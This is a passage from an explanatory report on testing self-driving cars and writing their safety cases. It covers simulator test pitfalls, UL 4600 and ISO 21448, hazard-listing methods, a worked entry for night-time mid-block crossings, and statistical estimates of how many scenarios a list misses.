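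Engineers can avoid these losses by using the filters to sort crashes instead of deleting them. For a crash that seems unavoidable, they can restart the simulation ten seconds earlier and let the ADS choose its own speed. If the crash still happens, they can compare the impact speed with the speed under full braking. They should also publish how many crashes each filter removed, because engineers who report three failures after discarding 500 may have discarded the important ones.

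Tests can also be too easy. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green light and drives through without changing speed. It passes, but nobody can tell whether it would have stopped at a red light.

### Would the same failure happen again?

Engineers usually expect a car that passes a hard test to pass an easier version. If it stops for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it should also stop for one 30 metres ahead. Li and colleagues call this property "rationality". They call a related property "determinacy", which means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point should also complete it when the test begins partway through. Most of the eight open-source driving systems they tested did not have these properties.

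Some of the methods described above have weaknesses. The Michigan competency test's statement of confidence depends on the assumption that a vehicle which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Foresee restarts drives partway through, so a car may crash in the clip only because the software no longer has its data from the preceding seconds. Engineers should confirm such a crash by running the whole drive with the other vehicle's changed behaviour.

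Tests need enough repeat runs to catch intermittent failures. If a system fails one run in ten under the same conditions, three runs will all pass 73% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently provide strong enough guarantees about essential properties of driving systems, and they want developers to design for rationality and determinacy from the start. Their results support this for the open-source systems they tested, but commercial systems may behave more consistently.

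### From the simulator to a commercial fleet

A failure can also come from the simulator. Naziri and Stocco found that some CARLA maps contain invisible objects that vehicles can hit. To avoid counting these false collisions, they had to start the vehicles slightly above the road and let them drop into place. Rain, tyre grip and sensor noise are harder to check because a simulation can look right and still be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys such differences between simulated and real tests.

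How accurate a simulator must be depends on what is being tested. FrenetiX only plans paths, so EVITA's tests of it can reveal a bad decision, such as merging into a gap that is too small, but they don't cover whether a camera would detect the other cars. The track tests at Mcity were considerably more realistic because they used a real vehicle's brakes, steering and tyres. But the other cars existed only in software, so the tests could not show whether the vehicle's sensors would have detected them on a real road.

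Crash rates for open-source software do not apply to commercial fleets. Cruise's robotaxis had driven a little over 5 million miles before the San Francisco crash, and at Autoware's estimated rate they would have had about 15,000 crashes over that distance. InterFuser and Transfuser are research systems, and the version of Apollo that Baidu publishes may differ from the software in its robotaxis.

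The types of mistake are more likely to carry over to other developers' cars. Any developer could check whether its cars, like Apollo, swerve into a wall when someone drifts into their lane. The search methods carry over too, because many need only the car's movements, not its source code. A regulator could apply the Michigan tests to a commercial robotaxi, but the company would have to let the testers feed simulated traffic into its software.

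## Safety cases: how scenarios are listed, and how much a list misses

A simulator can produce thousands of failures, and track tests, crashes and ordinary driving add more. Developers use a safety case to turn these findings into an argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use. The argument covers only the situations its writers listed, so its value depends heavily on how they made the list and how much they left out.

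### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from older industries. According to Wagner and Carlan's *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024), chemical plants had to write them from 1989 under British rules on major accident hazards, and Uber's self-driving group was the first to use one for self-driving cars.

A safety case contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. Its writers divide each broad claim into narrower ones until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. For example, the claim that a car avoids people who cross mid-block depends on at least three narrower claims:

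- The car detects them early enough, in the dark as well as in daylight.
- It predicts that they will keep crossing.
- It brakes in time once it has predicted a collision.

In Tempe, Uber's radar and brakes worked, but Uber would have had no good evidence for the claim about prediction, because its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Writing out the safety argument could have exposed this gap, but only if someone had thought to include people who cross mid-block.

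A safety case relies on assumptions about road users to connect its evidence to its claims. If a team tests only with dummies moving at 5 km/h, its results support a claim about pedestrians in general only if few people move faster. The wording of a claim can also contain an assumption. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* gives the example of a case for avoiding pedestrians that includes the action "maneuver around detected pedestrians". This action covers only the pedestrians the car detects, so the case needs a separate claim about detection.

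Wagner and Carlan, of the safety consultancy Edge Case Research, wrote their framework as a template that companies can adapt. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough in its operational design domain. Three groups of claims support this: that the organisation manages safety properly, that engineers have designed and tested the system rigorously, and that the operator finds and fixes problems on the road.

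They want companies to keep the safety case "live" by attaching safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a breach of that threshold means the claim may be false. "Lagging" indicators count harm and near misses, while "leading" ones measure earlier signs of trouble, such as how often perception fails. If a breach shows that an assumption was wrong, the company may have to ground its fleet while it finds the cause.

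### UL 4600's prompts

UL 4600 (third edition, UL 2023) is a US standard for writing and assessing the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. It does not require a car to stop within a certain distance. Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

Most of the standard consists of prompts, which are items a company has to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes four ranks: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A company may exclude a difficult item from the operational design domain, but it must argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk.

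The standard gives snow as an example. A company that excludes snow still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. The company could argue that the car can stop safely enough in its lane, and provide evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

The same reasoning applies to people who break traffic rules. A company might exclude pedestrians from its freeway specification because the law prohibits them there. Because some people ignore the ban, UL 4600 would still require the company to show either what the car does when someone walks onto the freeway or that this happens rarely enough to accept.

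The standard covers risks that pedestrians and other road users create by what they do or fail to do, including malicious physical acts. In one example, a crowd at a fire has spilled into the street. People move without regard to normal road use, the traffic lights have lost power, and several injured people are calling for robotaxis to take them to hospital. The car does not have to provide full service there, but the company must argue that the risk is acceptable.

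The third edition also added examples of vehicles left in unsafe positions after a crash. UL published it in March 2023, about six months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco. Cruise's engineers could have found in it a reason to examine what their cars did after a collision, although the examples may not have included a person under the car.

Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600's definition of "safe" is weak because it lets the safety case define acceptable risk, which gives the writers of the case considerable freedom. UL 4600 also leaves out how reliably a remote human controls or supervises the driving, so a company that relies on remote staff needs other evidence that they will give the right answers. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly let a Waymo pass a school bus.

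### Known and unknown scenarios

Most car makers also use ISO 26262, a standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen observe that it rests on an implicit assumption that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Under that assumption, a car would count as safe if it perfectly implemented a specification that left out jaywalkers.

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers systems that do what their designers intended and are still dangerous. It uses "insufficiency of specification" for what this report calls a specification gap, and "triggering condition" for the circumstance that makes the gap dangerous (ISO, 2022). In Tempe, the insufficiency was the missing goal, and the triggering condition was a person crossing mid-block.

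The standard divides scenarios according to whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Someone crosses mid-block and the car stops in time | Someone runs across and the car brakes too late |
| **Unknown** | Someone behaves in a way nobody listed, and the car copes | Someone behaves in a way nobody listed, and the car hits them |

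Engineers deal with a known hazard by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They have to search for unknown hazards first. They continue until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. A validation target sets how much evidence they need, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. Waymo's experience supports the objection, since the conflict between two requirements emerged when its cars passed real school buses. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

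ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by other people on the road and errors by remote assistants that can lead to hazards. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Someone who jumps in front of a robotaxi for fun could fit either description. UL 4600 is clearer because it includes malicious acts.

The University of York's guidance, known as SACE, describes how to look for hazardous scenarios systematically. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, first have developers describe the operating environment and the people and objects in it. The developers then divide each scenario into steps and find the points where the vehicle makes a decision. At each one, they compare the real situation with the software's estimate of it and work out the result of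 every available action. For a pedestrian crossing mid-block, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Is someone crossing? | Software's estimate | Car's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Crossing | Brakes | Safe if there is room |
| Yes | Standing still | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| No | Crossing | Brakes hard | Possible collision from behind |
| No | Nobody there | Keeps its speed | Safe |

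The second row describes the Tempe crash. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the situation and the car's decision, and treat the software's wrong estimate only as a possible cause. Uber's engineers could therefore have listed "someone crosses mid-block and the car keeps its speed" without foreseeing that the software would repeatedly change how it classified Herzberg.

The method still depends on in how much detail the developers describe the environment. If the description contains only "pedestrian at a crosswalk", no later step will add a pedestrian elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues recommend listing children and adults separately where the difference affects safety, but warn that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

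They also state that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. Yet their safety case template includes the claim that "all hazardous scenarios" have been identified, which the text softens to "sufficiently". It would be more honest to estimate how many are missing.

### Five ways to fill the list

Developers can draw on several sources, each with its own blind spots:

| Source | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
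|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Behaviour that has already hurt people | Near misses and new kinds of behaviour |
| Traffic law, with each rule turned into an offence | Offences, including rare ones | Lawful behaviour that surprises the car |
| Structured hazard analysis | Wrong decisions in situations nobody has met | People and objects missing from the description |
| Recorded driving | How people really behave, and how often | Rare behaviour and emergencies |
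| Expert prompts | Lessons from other companies and industries | Whatever the experts have not met or imagined |

A team can quickly turn a traffic code into a list of offences by negating each rule, so that "drivers must stop at a red light" becomes "a driver does not stop at a red light". But the list depends on the country. Pedestrians in Britain may lawfully cross most roads mid-block, so British law would not produce Herzberg's crossing. The list would also miss a police traffic break, because the officers who weave across the freeway are not committing an offence.

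Engineers also need numbers to test an offence, since a driver may run a red light at 10 mph or at 60. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes how to set them. For each road user in each scenario, the team decides whether each property of movement, such as speed or braking, affects safety. For each property that does, the team sets a limit on what it considers reasonably foreseeable. IEEE treats its scenarios as building blocks that developers can combine and does not claim they are exhaustive.

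Using several sources helps but does not make the list complete. Waymo combined three and still found that its scenarios missed a quarter of the simulated collisions it reviewed.

The overlap between two lists can show roughly how many items are missing from both. Suppose a team finds 80 kinds of dangerous behaviour in crash records, and experts who have not seen that list name 60. If 48 appear on both lists, the crash records contain 80% of the kinds the experts named. If the records also contain 80% of all kinds, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

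This estimate assumes the lists are independent. Experts often learn from the same crashes that appear in the records, so both lists will tend to contain and omit the same items. The true number missing is then higher than eight.

### One entry in full: crossing mid-block at night

The following entry shows what a safety case could contain for one kind of rule-breaker, an adult who steps into a car's path at night on a lit street with a 30 mph limit and no crosswalk nearby. Nothing hides the person beforehand. The figures are illustrative, except for the top speed of 4.6 metres per second, which IEEE's review of earlier research gives for jaywalkers at junctions.

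| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car does not hit anyone who steps out at least 1.5 seconds ahead of it, and does all it can to reduce the harm to anyone who steps out later |
| Behavioural assumption | People step out at least 1.5 seconds ahead and move at up to 4.6 m/s |
| Data source | 2,000 mid-block crossings filmed at night in the district the car will serve; 10 people (0.5%) stepped out later than assumed |
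| Response inside the assumption | Start braking within 0.3 seconds and stop without contact |
| Response outside it | Brake fully at once, even if this only softens the impact, and stay stationary after a collision until the person's position is known |
| Tests | Dummies that step out 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 seconds ahead, on dry and wet roads |
| Road monitoring | Reaction times, near misses, and the share of people who step out later than assumed |
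| Trigger for revision | Any contact, or 20 or more late crossings in a batch of 2,000 |

The assumption determines how fast the car may drive. A car at speed v that reacts in t seconds and brakes at a rate a can stop for someone T seconds ahead if

v·t + v² / (2a) ≤ v·T, which gives v ≤ 2a(T − t).

On a dry road, with braking of 6.56 m/s², the highest speed is 2 × 6.56 × 1.2 = 15.7 m/s, or 35 mph, so the car can drive at the 30 mph limit. If rain reduces braking to 5 m/s², the highest speed is 12 m/s, or 27 mph, so the car has to slow down. The 1.5 seconds in the specification is the only stated reason the engineers have for requiring the lower speed.

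The 4.6 m/s limit affects how early the car has to respond to people still on the pavement. Someone running at that speed from 2 metres behind the kerb reaches the road in 0.43 seconds. Because IEEE's figure comes from junctions, the team should also measure running speeds in its own footage.

The "outside" row covers the ten people who stepped out late. If one of them appears 12 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, about 0.9 seconds away, the car cannot stop in time, but braking fully after 0.3 seconds cuts the impact speed to about 19 mph. The company has to argue that this remaining risk is acceptable. If most late crossings happen outside a few bars at closing time, it could instead require the car to drive more slowly there.

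On the track, the team should vary the dummies and their movements as well as the timing. One dummy should be in black, one should have reflective strips and one should be pushing a bicycle, and some should turn back halfway. At 1.5 seconds, the car must not touch the dummy. At 1.2 and 0.9 seconds, the impact speed should be no higher than full braking would produce. Engineers can add simulations in which they deliberately change the software's label for the person, as happened by accident in Tempe.

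The threshold of 20 allows for chance. If 0.5% of people still step out late, a batch of 2,000 crossings will include 10 such cases on average, and 20 or more in only about one batch in 300. A count of 20 is therefore good evidence that people behave differently from those in the film. They may have learned that robotaxis stop, or the company may have started to serve a different kind of street. The team would then have to change the 1.5-second figure, recalculate the permitted speeds and repeat the tests.

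### Estimating what the list misses

The simplest calculation starts from driving without a failure. If a certain failure has probability p on each mile, the chance of no failures in n independent miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Engineers who have observed no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below

3/n per mile.

Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. If a kind of failure had never occurred in that distance, the bound on its rate would be one per 19 million miles. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or one per 12 million miles.

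The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the software does not change. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a single rate clearly implausible, because the risk in heavy rain differs from the risk on a sunny day. He estimates a separate rate for each driving condition and the share of time the car spends in each.

In one of his illustrations, a car drives 100 miles in five conditions without an accident. He had expected it to spend about 10% of its time in the riskiest condition, but it drove 45 miles there. Based on the averages of his starting distributions, the estimated overall risk rises from about 2.3 to 3.0 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though the estimated risk in each condition falls. These rates are far higher than real ones, but the effect matters for robotaxis. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a nightlife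 district meets more people who cross unexpectedly, so its earlier miles are weaker evidence of safety.

The bound of 3/n also applies to one kind of failure that engineers have already named. To estimate how often they will meet something new, they can use the Good-Turing estimate, which is

number of types seen exactly once / total number of events.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into types. If 40 types have occurred only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is because, if one recorded event were removed at random, there would be a 40 in 10,000 chance that its type did not appear among the rest, which would make it new. A fleet that records 1,000 such events a day would meet about four new types a day at first.

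This estimate also assumes that the events are independent, that they come from the same mix of traffic as future ones, and that the fleet records them all, including those its software failed to notice. Engineers must sort events into types consistently, because "pedestrian crosses mid-block" may be a common type, while "pedestrian crosses mid-block carrying a ladder" may be a type seen only once. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the next new type will be.

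Philip Koopman argues that the chance of encountering something new may fall very slowly, because surprises can follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, each rare type is unlikely, but there are so many rare types that together they make up a large share of all surprises. Fixing each surprise after it occurs then achieves little, because the next one will probably be different.

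Compare two cities in which a car meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. In one, there are 10 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. In the other, there are 10,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Suppose engineers drive 1 million miles in each city and perfectly fix every type they meet:

| | City with 10 types | City with 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
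| Surprises met | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types fixed | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Fall in the rate of surprises | Almost 100% | About 1% |

The engineers have made ten times as many repairs in the second city, but their vehicles are hardly safer. They could recognise the problem from the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. In the first city, almost no type has occurred only once by the end. In the second, nearly every type has, so the estimate is about 99%.

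Real traffic is probably somewhere between these extremes. Drivers running red lights and people crossing mid-block are common types that engineers can list and address. For the rest, a general requirement works better than a longer list. For example, a rule to slow down whenever something blocks the view protects people who might come out from behind it, whatever their reason. Hawkins and colleagues want systems that can adapt safely to events nobody anticipated.

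### What companies disclose about rule-breakers

Companies have published the general structure of their safety cases, which is not the same as publishing the cases themselves. According to Wagner and Carlan's summary, Waymo's 2023 framework is meant to show the absence of unreasonable risk. It divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones, and its argument has three layers, covering the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Waymo also has a procedure for judging how credible its arguments and evidence are.

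Someone who crosses against a signal would presumably come under the "driving behaviour" heading. But the headings don't show how fast Waymo assumes that person might run, or how close to a car they might step out. Waymo's published account of its collision avoidance tests is more informative, though it also leaves out important figures.

Aurora, a self-driving truck company that bought Uber's self-driving group, has published the first four levels of its safety argument. One claim is that the vehicle is "proficient during nominal operation", and another is that it is resilient to "reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". It is unclear from the wording which claim covers jaywalkers. People cross mid-block every day in many cities, and the classification could affect how thoroughly engineers test for them.

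UL 4600 would not force either company to publish more. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by Koopman, who helped to write the standard, confirms that a company need not reveal any technical part of its safety case to the public. To judge how a car treats rule-breakers, outsiders would need the assumptions about how road users behave, the data behind them, and how the car must respond when someone's behaviour falls outside them. A company could publish a table like the one for the night-time crossing without revealing its source code.

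### Where the law requires a safety case

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard unless a law or contract refers to it. The new UN regulation on automated driving will make a safety case part of type approval once it is in force. The parallel global technical regulation also has a section on safety cases.

One proposed amendment to that section, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would add "traffic behaviour" to wording about traffic laws, because the operational design domain does not include a definition of traffic behaviour. A safety case needs to address road users' behaviour separately because two cities can have the same roads, weather and laws, while pedestrians cross against the signal in only one of them. A company that moved its cars to that city from the other would need new evidence, even if the written operational design domain stayed the same.

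As of March 2026, the United States had no federal safety regulation specific to automated driving systems, and so no federal requirement for a safety case. Congress could change this, and states can set conditions through their own permits. NHTSA can also demand information after an incident, as it did when it asked Waymo how often its cars met stopped school buses. It would be better for a safety case to include that figure from the start.

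### Confirmation bias and independent review

Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team whose task is to argue that its car is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. If the same team also wrote the specification and forgot jaywalkers there, it can easily forget them again in the safety case.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but according to Koopman's guide, the assessor may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its parts connect, while experts within the development team judge the technical content. Such an audit may catch a claim with no evidence behind it, but is less likely to catch a plausible but wrong assumption about how people cross the road.

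Even outside reviewers may share a point of view. Koopman was at Edge Case Research when he led the development of UL 4600. The firm also reviewed Uber's safety case framework, published a framework of its own, and developed tools for maintaining safety cases. Its experience is valuable, but a regulator should not rely on one small group of specialists for the standard, the template and the review. As a sensible precaution, Wagner and Carlan invite others to attack their claims and evidence.

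Reviewers can be most useful before they read the company's safety case, by writing their own list of what road users might do. The company's list then cannot limit their thinking, and the overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of how many behaviours both have missed. Reviewers could also write the opposite argument, that the car will hit someone within a year, and require the company to answer it with evidence.

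Performance indicators depend less on what anyone thought to list, because the cases come from real traffic. But they reveal a mistake only after the public has been exposed to it, and the company decides what to count. A count of injury crashes, for example, would not have revealed that Waymo's vehicles were passing stopped school buses. Wagner and Carlan also accept that indicators take considerable work to set up, and that when one crosses its threshold, the company has to balance safety against keeping its service running.

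Confirmation bias is therefore a strong objection to a safety case that the company rarely updates and no one else reads. The objection is much weaker if outsiders have drawn up their own list of scenarios and the company publishes its indicators with thresholds fixed in advance. A company that has announced a limit of 20 late crossings in 2,000 cannot easily explain away the result when it reaches that limit.
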